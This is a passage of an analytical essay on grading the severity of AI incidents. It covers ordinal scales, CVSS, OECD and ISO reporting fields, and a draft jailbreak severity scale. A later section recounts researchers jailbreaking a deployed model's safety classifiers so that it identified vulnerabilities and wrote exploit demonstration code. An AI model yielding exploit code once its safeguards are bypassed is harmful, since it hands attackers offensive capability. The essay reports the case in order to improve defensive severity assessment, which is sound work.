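The categories without numbers are a harder problem. Physical harm, property damage, financial loss and privacy have counts or sums of money at most levels. For differential treatment, level 2 is "clear to systemic discrimination" and level 3 is "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". In the human rights column, both levels affect "thousands", so a grader has to tell a severe restriction from a major violation. These definitions are fixed only in that everyone receives the same words, and they are not much better than the adjectives many logging libraries use as definitions.

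### The same number in different columns

Even with perfect anchors, a reader could only compare incidents within a category. Mylius states that he means the scale only as a relative measure within each category, and he does not assert that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another.

The columns with numbers show why he is right to be careful. If equal levels meant equally bad outcomes, the boundaries between levels would imply a price for a human life:

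| Boundary | Deaths | Money | Implied price of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 to 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Level 3 to 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Level 4 to 5 | 1 million | $10 billion to $100 billion | $10,000 to $100,000 |

The price per death is ten to a hundred times lower in a large disaster because somebody chose round numbers for each column separately, not because anyone intended to claim that those deaths matter less.

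People compare across columns anyway. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a preset chart of severity by "highest rating in any category", and Saeri and colleagues told their experts to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm. Suppose one company leaks the names and addresses of two million customers and another's self-driving bus crashes and kills fifty people. The leak is level 4 for privacy and the crash is level 3 for physical harm, so the chart ranks the leak above the crash. This is the same mistake that the tutor and the hospital produced with their local definitions, even though everybody here followed a single table.

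Taking the highest grade also ignores when several harms occur together. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents that reached level 3 in several categories at once but never level 4, because the design had no way to combine categories.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their footnotes. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below the 10% line. They also argue that they needed some rubric to get estimates across such different harms, and used the best one they could find. That is a fair defence for a survey meant to set rough priorities, but it would be a poor one for a regulator who fined one company and not another because of a one-level difference between columns.

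A more cautious reader could keep the columns separate. The tracker has done this since 2025, using a chart that shows an incident's grade in every category. An incident can safely be called worse overall if it is at least as bad as another in every category and worse in one. By that test, neither the leak nor the crash is worse than the other. Ranking them would require somebody to decide how many people's privacy is worth a life, and reusing the same five numbers in a grading table can't by itself settle that.

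### Why averaging grades goes wrong

A different problem arises within a single column. The levels are ordinal, like syslog's, but people are tempted to average them anyway.

Suppose a maker of aircraft software has three incidents. Two cause only bruises and the third kills 300 people, so the grades for physical harm are 1, 1 and 4. A maker of warehouse robots also has three. Two cause serious fractures and the third kills two workers, so the grades are 2, 2 and 3. The numbers 1 to 5 are only labels, and 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 would put the levels in the same order. But the choice of labels changes the result:

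| Numbers for the five levels | Average, aircraft software | Average, warehouse robots | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.00 | 2.33 | Warehouse robots |
| 1, 2, 3, 10, 100 | 4.00 | 2.33 | Aircraft software |

With the usual numbers, the company whose product killed 300 people ranks ahead of the one whose product killed two. Using the median, the middle grade, avoids the choice of labels but doesn't help here, because the medians are 1 and 2 and the 300 deaths don't affect the comparison.

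Saeri and colleagues report averages of this kind. Three risks tie for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. But experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may not be real, but the tied means don't show that the risks might differ at all. An expert who is certain of level 4 contributes the same mean as one who is split evenly between levels 3 and 5, although the second sees a 50% chance of a million deaths. The probability of reaching level 5 is a better figure to quote because it requires no assumption about the distances between levels.

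### Two attempts to use order alone

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose a measure called AIH for comparing harms. They note that people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. AIH is therefore supposed to depend only on the order of the severity levels.

The calculation uses M levels, ordered from least to most severe. F_k is the share of a category's incidents at level k or below. The points (F_k, k/M) are joined by straight lines starting from (0, 0), and the result is the area under those lines. A category with many severe incidents has a larger area because its line rises steeply on the left of the graph.

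The strip of this area that belongs to level k has width f_k and an average height of (k − ½)/M. Adding the strips gives:

AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

So AIH is the average rank on a different scale. Plotting k/M spaces the levels equally, which is the assumption Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. With five levels, the aircraft software company scores (2 − 0.5)/5 = 0.30 and the robot company scores 0.37, so AIH is wrong in the same way as the ordinary average.

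Vei and colleagues come close to saying this. They prove that AIH is a linear function of an older measure, the Criticality Index, which they describe as an average rank. They see this as support for AIH, and it does show that the new measure behaves like an established one. It also means that AIH depends on the distances between levels as much as the average does.

Vei and colleagues' demonstration has a further complication, because its ranks describe who suffered the harm rather than how bad it was. They used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents and ranked nine groups, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. They call the order illustrative and let users substitute their own. A few random swaps of neighbouring groups barely changed the results.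 But the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86 when they tried the most and least favourable orders for each category, so most of the result depends on a judgement about whose suffering counts as more severe.

Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, this time using grades for harm itself. Among direct harms, malicious content had the highest score, 0.359, and environmental harm the lowest, 0.250. Under the formula, these scores correspond to average grades of about 1.65 and 1.00. Comparing them also means treating a 3 for malicious content as equal to a 3 for environmental damage, which Mylius declined to do. Cutting all the money thresholds to a tenth would probably raise the score for financial harm, even though the incidents would be the same.

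Giudici and colleagues' main proposal uses Lorenz zonoids. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally people share something, typically income, and a zonoid extends the idea to several quantities at once. The tracker has separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm, so they count the incidents at each of the five levels for each type of harm. They then calculate how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels. This avoids assuming distances between levels, because the calculation doesn't use the level numbers.

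The calculation also doesn't use the order of the levels, so swapping the counts for levels 1 and 5 would give the same result. A category with every incident at a single level, whichever level that was, would score 0.462 on one of Giudici and colleagues' two main indices. Environmental harm comes top with 0.461 because almost every incident did negligible environmental harm. Malicious content, which had the highest direct AIH, comes last. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, and they advise readers to look at AIH as well. Given that warning, it is hard to see why a high value should guide priorities, though they suggest it might help.

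The order of the levels is sometimes enough to compare two companies. If the share of one company's incidents at or above each level is never smaller than the other's, and is larger for at least one level, its record is worse whatever numbers anyone gives the levels. This test can't rank the two companies in the example. All of the robot company's incidents are at level 2 or above, against a third of the aircraft software company's, but only the aircraft software company has one at level 4. To rank them, somebody has to decide how many fractures are as bad as a death. Better statistics won't remove the need for that decision, though a good summary can show where it was made.

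### Ordinary incidents on a scale that ends in catastrophe

A scale that extends to a million deaths has few levels left for smaller harms. Of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues examined, 1,166 (more than three quarters) are at level 1 for direct financial harm. For direct environmental damage, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* records only one incident above level 1.

Many incidents belong at level 1 because they did no harm of that type, but level 1 also includes real losses. Under the Delphi anchors, the pensioner who loses $9,000 gets the same grade for financial loss as somebody who loses nothing. A bank would learn almost nothing from these grades about whether its customers were losing more to voice-cloning scams this year. At the other end, level 4 for physical harm runs from 100 deaths to a million, so the worst incident in it could be ten thousand times as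 deadly as the mildest.

Giudici and colleagues count ten incidents at level 5, the top level, for direct financial harm. If the tracker used the Delphi thresholds, each would have cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker sets its top level lower or the language model misgraded some reports, and a reader can't tell which from the grade alone.

Adding levels would spread ordinary incidents across more grades, but the tracker has already gone from eleven possible scores to five, a change intended to make grading more consistent. A hospital could instead keep a finer scale for its own work alongside the shared one. This is sensible, and similar to how Atlassian keeps priority separate from severity, but it would give outsiders no more detail than they have now.

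For countable harms, it may be better to record the count and treat the level as a summary of it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate how many cases of harm each database entry contains. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 they found twelve entries containing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few entries described large numbers of people at once. They also estimate exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm, so that an increase in cases caused by more people using a product isn't mistaken for the product becoming more dangerous.

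The wide range in the 2025 figure shows how little anyone knows about the true number, which a single grade would have hidden. Counting works less well for the categories where the anchors were already vague. There are no agreed units of damage to democratic norms, and an incident that undermines trust in one election is not obviously half as bad as one that undermines trust in two.

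## The view that event and context should be scored separately

On a third view, a report should describe the event and its context separately, and anyone who needs a grade can then derive one. Even on a fixed scale, someone has to assess how much harm an error did or could have done in a particular setting. If the report contains only the grade, nobody else can check or redo that assessment.

A company with local definitions reports the grade L_c(h(e, c)), and a collector who doesn't know the rule L_c can't recover the harm from that grade. On the third view, the company reports the event e and the context c, and the collector applies its own rule L. This mostly complements fixed definitions by supplying the information they are applied to. Computer security has used a system of this kind for about twenty years.

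### How CVSS scores a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams who respond to computer security incidents. Version 3.1 has three groups of metrics. The base group covers the properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs. The temporal group covers things that change over time, such as whether attackers have working code or whether a fix exists. The environmental group adjusts the score for a particular organisation.

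The software's maker usually publishes the base score. The organisation that runs the software supplies the environmental values, because it knows best what an attack would do there.

Four of the eight base metrics describe how easy the flaw is to exploit: how close the attacker has to get, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another user has to do something. A fifth, Scope, records whether the damage can spread past the component's security boundary. The other three grade the loss of confidentiality (somebody reads data they shouldn't), integrity (somebody alters it) and availability (the system stops working). The person scoring the flaw can't know everywhere the software runs, so they assume a "reasonable worst case" for the base score.

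An organisation can then adjust the score by overriding a base metric, for example if its copy of the program runs with fewer privileges than usual. It can also rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability each matter to it. A Low rating multiplies the corresponding impact by 0.5, Medium leaves it unchanged, and High multiplies it by 1.5.

### One flaw with three scores

Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit, without an account and without tricking a user, to read all the data on a server. The attacker can't change the data or stop the server. FIRST assigns a constant to each metric value, and a total loss of confidentiality is 0.56. With C, I and A for the three losses, the base score is:

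Combined impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

The environmental score uses the same steps, except that the confidentiality requirement multiplies 0.56 first:

| Where the flaw is | Confidentiality requirement | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Rating |
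|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in particular (base score) | Not set, counts as Medium | 3.595 | 3.887 | 7.5 | High |
| A cafeteria's menu screens | Low | 6.42 × 0.28 = 1.798 | 3.887 | 5.7 | Medium |
| A clinic's patient records | High | 6.42 × 0.84 = 5.393 | 3.887 | 9.3 | Critical |

The cafeteria example comes from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026. In it, the menu is public, and employees can ask the staff about lunch if the screens fail.

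Raising a requirement from Medium to High changes nothing when all three impact metrics are High, because the formula caps the combined impact at 0.915 and three High impacts already reach that cap (1 − 0.44³ = 0.915). A single High impact rises only from 0.56 to 0.84, so the score can still increase. A note in the 3.1 specification seems to contradict the last row because, according to the note, the change has no effect if the impact metrics are High, but this is true only when all three are.

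The clinic could also override a base metric. If only computers on its own network could reach the server, exploitability would fall to 2.835 and the score to 8.3.

A score alone doesn't identify the flaw. If the same attacker could knock the server offline but read nothing, the base score would also be 7.5, because a total loss of availability has the same constant, 0.56. An organisation that needs its server running but keeps only public data on it would want to fix the availability flaw first. Unlike a syslog Priority of 165, which a collector can split back into facility 20 and level 5, a score of 7.5 can't be converted back into the values that produced it. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the vector string, a short code that lists those values.

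The constants in the formula make its scores look more objective than they are. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical by judgement, then worked with the firm Deloitte & Touche to tune the formula until its scores matched those ratings to within half a point.

The environmental half also makes the score depend on local definitions again. A High requirement means that a loss would probably have a "catastrophic adverse effect" on the organisation or on people associated with it, such as its customers. A village clinic and a national health service could both truthfully choose High, and both would get 9.3. Other people can compare the base scores of two flaws, but an environmental score mainly helps an organisation rank its own problems.

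### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) labels each score with the metric groups used to calculate it. CVSS-B uses only base metrics, CVSS-BT adds threat metrics (the successor to the temporal group), CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics to the base, and CVSS-BTE uses all three. A score labeled "9.3 CVSS-B" has therefore not been adjusted for a particular place. FIRST also replaced Scope with separate grades for damage to the flawed system and to other systems, and added supplemental metrics, which describe matters such as recovery but don't affect the score.

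Version 4.0 also changed the default for a blank security requirement from Medium in version 3.1 to High. Local requirements could raise or lower the old base score, but the new one starts near the top, so most adjustments lower it. An organisation that never fills in its context will now mostly overstate its problems, which is probably safer than understating them.

Adjusting for context can change a score greatly. An example flaw in FIRST's guide starts at 9.3, and a firewall lowers it to 8.7. Several more protections, including ones that limit the damage from a successful attack, lower it to 1.0. If nobody has reported an exploit, it falls to 0.1.

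Version 4.0 also lets an organisation record that a flaw could injure people. But every predictable injury from "major injuries to one or more persons" upwards gets the same value, so the score doesn't distinguish one death from fifty.

Finally, FIRST replaced the formula with a lookup table, with small corrections within each set of values. To build the table, FIRST grouped about 15 million combinations of values into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and ranked them from least to most severe. Nobody can work out a score by hand any more, but the method's reliance on expert opinion is now more explicit.

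### Regrading the wrong dose

To apply the idea to the invented drug dose, a collector would need at least five facts from each company:

- the task the system was doing
- who was using it
- what it could act on, such as a patient's record or only a chat window
- which human check stood between its output and any harm
- how many people were exposed to the error

The table fills these in for the three products and shows the grade each company gave under its own definitions. The last row is the collector's and is only illustrative. It uses the physical harm column from the Delphi study, where level 3 starts at one casualty, and assumes a reasonable worst case, as CVSS does.

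| | Hospital ordering tool | Pharmacy tutor | Novel-writing app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own grade | Warning | Critical | Informational |
| Task | Drafting prescriptions | Exam practice | Writing fiction |
| Users | Doctors | Students | Novelists |
| Could act on | Draft orders for real patients | The lesson | The manuscript |
| Human check | Doctor signs, pharmacist reviews | Textbook or supervisor, later | None |
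| People exposed | 40 patients | 3,000 students | 1 novelist |
| Collector's grade, 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The hospital's report moves from the middle to the top, and the collector didn't have to find out what any of the companies meant by "critical". The tutor exposed far more people than the hospital did, but nobody uses an exam question to decide a patient's dose. If the collector learned that nurses were using the tutor to look up doses on the ward, it would have to raise the tutor's grade to 3 as well.

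The human check is the hardest fact to record properly. Suppose the doctors sign all forty drafts. If the pharmacists catch 95% of such errors, an average of two wrong doses will reach patients. If they catch 99.9%, the chance that at least one gets through is about 4%. A form with a box for "human review: yes" would not show this difference, and few hospitals are likely to know their own catch rate.

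Recorded facts also stay useful when the scale changes, as the MIT tracker's scale did in 2025. A collector who has the facts can apply the new definitions to every past report instead of guessing how to convert the old grades. A medicines regulator and an education ministry could also grade the same reports by different rules to suit their own purposes.

The CVSS base score transfers badly to general-purpose AI models because, unlike a database, they have no typical deployment. Analysts assign the base score before considering any particular deployment, and FIRST explains that the reasonable worst case should fit how people typically deploy the product. If the worst case for a false statement about a drug is that somebody dies, then nearly every false statement about drugs, wiring or brakes gets the same high base score, and the score no longer separates them. It would be better to copy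 the CVSS vector string than the base score, by describing the event (what the output was, how wrong it was and how often it recurs) and waiting for the context before giving it any number.

### Where syslog could carry the facts

A syslog message already has room for these facts. One place is the facility code, which includes values for local use. But the code is a crude label, and one site's "local use 4" may mean something different from another's.

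Structured data is more promising. In Gerhards's format, it sits between the message header and the free text, and consists of named elements that contain labelled values. An originator could send an element for deployment context with task="prescribing" and check="pharmacist", and software could read it without interpreting prose. A receiver that shortens an overlong message has to cut from the end, so structured data is more likely to survive than the free text after it.

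The format doesn't define the vocabulary. If one company writes "pharmacist" and another writes "clinical review", a collector still has to guess. Companies have to agree on the fields and their permitted values.

### What the OECD form and the ISO draft contain

The OECD's reporting form is an attempt at such a list. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten because at least three of the sources had them, and another nineteen because they added something important. But the form covers the five facts only roughly:

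| Fact | Nearest field in the OECD form | What the field leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task of the system, such as forecasting or content generation | All three products could count as content generation |
| Users | Affected stakeholders, such as consumers or workers | The doctor uses the tool, but the patient is affected |
| What it could act on | Maximum autonomy level | How independently the system acts, but not on what |
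| Human check | Maximum autonomy level again, from human support to "human-out-of-the-loop" | How often the human catches an error |
| People exposed | Breadth of deployment, and the number of people affected | People who were exposed but not harmed |

All of these fields are optional, while severity and type of harm are compulsory. Someone who wants to regrade incidents would want the reverse. Perset and colleagues kept the compulsory fields few to make reporting easier, which is reasonable if members of the public are to file reports. They also allow others to make more fields compulsory, and a regulator that receives reports from companies could do so.

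An international standard may eventually replace the form. In spring 2025 the OECD asked the joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, to turn its framework into a standard, and the committee agreed. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD framework has. The largest category describes the harm. Garris wants the draft to stay compatible with the OECD framework, so it will probably keep the severity field.

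The draft's scope has grown since the project began. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870*, the original proposal covered incidents "that have occurred". The definition Garris presents covers any event that "results or can result in harm", and a note to it includes near misses. Near-miss reports need context even more than other reports do, because they have no outcome to grade.

The standard will not settle who must report an incident, when, or to whom. ISO lists the project as under development, and Garris gives October 2027 as the target date. Until it is published, companies that want to describe context in a common format have the OECD's optional fields and whatever their regulators require.

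### OWASP's score for AI systems

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has tried to adapt CVSS to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, as it stood in August 2025, uses CVSS's measures of how easy an attack is and its environmental requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It adds a fourth environmental requirement, for societal impact, and nine metrics specific to AI, such as the model's robustness and the sensitivity of its data.

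This scheme mixes event and context. One of the nine AI metrics, decision criticality, depends partly on whether the system does safety-critical work such as medical diagnosis, which is a fact about the deployment. The hospital tool and the novel-writing app would therefore get different values on this metric before anyone scored the environmental ones, even though both run on the same model. Societal impact appears both in the AI metric for ethics and as an environmental requirement, so the same concern can count twice.

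The arithmetic is also odd. OWASP has raters score the parts of each AI metric from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, and then multiplies the nine metrics together. If all nine are 0.8, which is in the "Critical/High" band, the product is only 0.13. A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so a medical chatbot with dangerous answers and no safeguards would get an AI-specific score of zero if its data were perfectly protected. The list of metrics is a useful reminder of what to ask about an AI system, but their product is a poor way to rank incidents.

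### Published scores that nobody adjusts

CVSS works as intended only if organisations add their own context, and most apparently don't. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, wrote that only the base group had been in practical use before version 4.0. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* says organisations rarely apply the additional metrics. Both companies sell vulnerability management products, so they have some interest in criticising base scores used alone, and neither reports how many organisations apply the other metrics.

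The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where many people look up scores, supplies only base metrics. FIRST describes adding environmental metrics alone as "rare" and regards combining them with threat metrics as a mark of a very mature organisation. Twenty years after the first version of CVSS, Kaspersky wrote in *All about CVSS* that the scoring rules "continue to be misused".

The most likely reason is the work involved. Threat data is available from public sources, some of them free, but an organisation must produce its own environmental data, often for thousands of machines. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Mayuresh Dani of the security company Qualys predicted that organisations without enough staff would leave the fields empty and use the supplier's scores.

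This is discouraging for AI incident reports. Security teams have a standard formula, a free calculator and a direct interest in knowing which of their own machines to fix first. Companies that report AI incidents would mostly be filling in context for other people's benefit, so they will leave many of the fields blank if they are optional.

A collector could borrow the rule from version 4.0 and assume the worst when a report leaves something blank. If a report doesn't mention a human check, the collector would grade it as if there were none. Companies with good safeguards would then have a reason to describe them. But a small firm with no time for paperwork would look more dangerous than it is, and a firm that exaggerated its safeguards would benefit.

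### Facts that are secret, unknown or wrong

Some context is sensitive. The number of people who use a product is commercial information, and a list of what an AI agent can act on, with the checks that limit it, would help an attacker. Perset and colleagues want countries to share information about incidents without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property or security laws, which leaves companies many grounds for withholding context. A regulator could receive the full facts in confidence and publish only its own grade. Outside researchers would then have to trust the regulator's work, although they could still compare the grades it gave to different incidents.

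In other cases no single party has all the facts. FIRST notes that vendors don't try to account for context because they may not know how customers use their products. The developer of an AI model may know which version produced the wrong dose but not that a hospital was using it, while the hospital knows its patients and pharmacists but may not know that the model changed recently. The collector might need a report from each, and a way to tell that both reports concern the same event.

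Wrong facts may do more damage than missing ones. If an organisation's records show a firewall that somebody removed last year, it will treat an exposed server as protected and lower the score. FIRST concedes that a typical organisation's records of its equipment are far from complete and accurate, but argues that "some data is always better than none". That is doubtful when the data lowers a score, though FIRST does recommend confirming that a protection works before taking credit for it.

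Two organisations with identical servers could get different scores even if both have their facts right, because FIRST lets each organisation decide how much credit a protection deserves. In one of its examples, where only administrators can reach a server, an analyst may set the required privileges to Low or High "based on risk tolerance". For AI incidents, companies should report the facts and leave the adjustment to the collector, which can at least apply one rule to everybody, though two people at the collector might still apply it differently.

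### A flaw is not an incident

CVSS scores flaws, and a flaw can exist for years without hurting anyone. The same flaw is in every copy of the software, so one score can serve thousands of organisations. An incident happens once, to particular people, and usually has an outcome that somebody can look up. If a patient has died, a grader doesn't need to estimate a reasonable worst case.

Many AI incidents don't involve a flaw in the CVSS sense. When a criminal clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money, the voice software may be working as its makers intended. There is nothing to patch, and metrics for attack complexity and required privileges don't describe what went wrong.

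CVSS also leaves out most of what people want to know about an incident. Both versions exclude monetary losses, threats to life and the number of customers affected, which FIRST suggests organisations consider separately. The fixed scales for AI harm use similar measures. A collector could adopt CVSS's practice of recording the values behind a score, but it would have to find its definitions of harm elsewhere.

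The analogy works better for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past an AI model's safeguards. A jailbreak can exist before anyone has used it to do harm, and it may work in every product built on the same model. The competing labs that are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks can therefore take more from CVSS than they could for an incident scale.

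## The jailbreak severity scale drafted by competing labs

The labs began drafting their scale after a dispute in June 2026 over Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but the US government considered it serious enough to restrict who could use the model. The two sides had no common measure of severity and used words that described different things.

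### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two models on June 9, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says it finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers.

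US officials soon learned of a report from the Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had gotten the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US national security think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, though Anthropic mentions only Amazon.

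On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CNAS calls this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

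### What each side meant by severe

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS wrote that the severity of the finding "remains contested" and quoted both sides. Anthropic had described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which there was only "verbal evidence", while the administration had described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner".

These descriptions are compatible because "narrow" refers to how many tasks a technique works on, and "highly credible" refers to who reported it. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if the one thing it unlocks is harmful enough, and neither side had said how harmful this one was.

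The government's case is easiest to understand from what officials could have known on June 12. A trusted company had bypassed the safeguards of a model released three days earlier, and those safeguards were the main barrier between the public and the abilities of Mythos 5. CNAS notes that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 described another jailbreak, which staff at the UK's AI Security Institute developed for single exchanges within hours and extended to longer tasks within days. CNAS also says that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the Amazon jailbreak and disable access. If nobody yet knew how far the technique reached, waiting could reasonably seem riskier than a temporary shutdown.

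Anthropic presented its case on June 30, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon for about two weeks. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

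Anthropic also said that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor.

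The comparison with other models is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence of what a more determined attacker could have got with the same technique. In its post, Anthropic gives a conclusion on the second point but not the tests behind it. Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about the safeguards as a whole, which could still have a serious hole.

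The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't show who was right about the severity either, because the risk had changed by then. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests.

Disputes like this seem to be common, though they rarely result in a product going offline. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Labs listen to its findings but contest their severity and decide for themselves when to update safeguards.

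### How four scores become a level

Anthropic pointed out that software security has CVSS but jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners joined it in drafting one. One of these companies reported the June finding and is now helping to decide how later findings will be graded. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* ranks the announcement among the year's more consequential AI safety posts, though more because of the export controls than its technical details.

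In a later post, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels, and unlike in syslog, a higher number is worse. CJS-0 means None, which Anthropic also calls Informational, and the levels above it rise through Low, Medium and High to Critical, which is CJS-4. Raters score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
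|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct offensive tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
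| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, but capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but produces the work of a top security expert is high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain falls if an expert has to pick out the working parts of mostly useless output, because the attacker then has to supply the judgement.

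The rater gets from the scores to a level in four steps:

1. Score capability gain, where the maximum is 4. If it is 0, stop and grade the finding CJS-0.
2. Otherwise score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into an initial level, using a table of cut-offs.
4. Raise the level if the total seems to understate the real risk. The rater may not lower it.

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the last. It may seem odd to reach an exponential scale by addition, but the two can fit together. Let G, B, E and D be the scores on the four axes, and suppose that every point multiplies the risk by the same factor r. Then, for some constant k:

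Risk = k × r^G × r^B × r^E × r^D = k × r^(G + B + E + D)

If r were 2, a jailbreak with three more points than another would carry eight times the risk. The rule about a capability gain of 0 also makes sense, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, no matter how easy it is to find. Unlike in OWASP's scoring system for AI, a zero on any other axis doesn't cancel the rest of the score.

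The scale assumes that a point is worth the same on every axis, which is doubtful. A jailbreak that scores 1 on each axis has a total of 4, as does one that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the rest. The first gives attackers a slight advantage in a few tasks, while the second does expert-level work with severe consequences, though only on one target and for someone highly skilled. Both get the same initial level, but Anthropic offers no evidence that they carry the same risk.

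A rater can correct this in the fourth step. For example, Anthropic says a jailbreak that reveals a new critical vulnerability in widely used software might deserve a higher level even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Its other two reasons for raising the level are that a jailbreak has no near-term fix and that it becomes more dangerous when combined with other open findings.

The lack of a fix is a different kind of reason, because it concerns how long people stay exposed rather than what an attacker can do. A reader who sees CJS-3 can't tell whether the jailbreak is very powerful or is weaker but will take months to fix. Syslog's Emergency and Alert levels have the same problem. Companies could avoid most of the confusion by publishing the four scores and the reason for any increase next to the level, as CVSS users do with the values behind a score.

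On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably score 0 for capability gain, so it would be CJS-0 and nobody would need to score the other axes. An official might reply that the same technique could find harder vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, and score the finding 2 or 3. The two sides could test this disagreement by trying the technique on harder targets and giving the same targets to other models, which would be better than arguing over whether "narrow" or "highly credible" is the better description. The scale would have helped less on June 12, before those tests, unless it also had a default score for any axis that nobody had examined.

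### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak can receive different grades at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a popular program for writing log messages, which became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and gotten it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been large, provided no other tool or model could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the gain would be zero and the finding would be graded CJS-0.

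Severity depends partly on whether an attacker could get the result some other way. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task requires.

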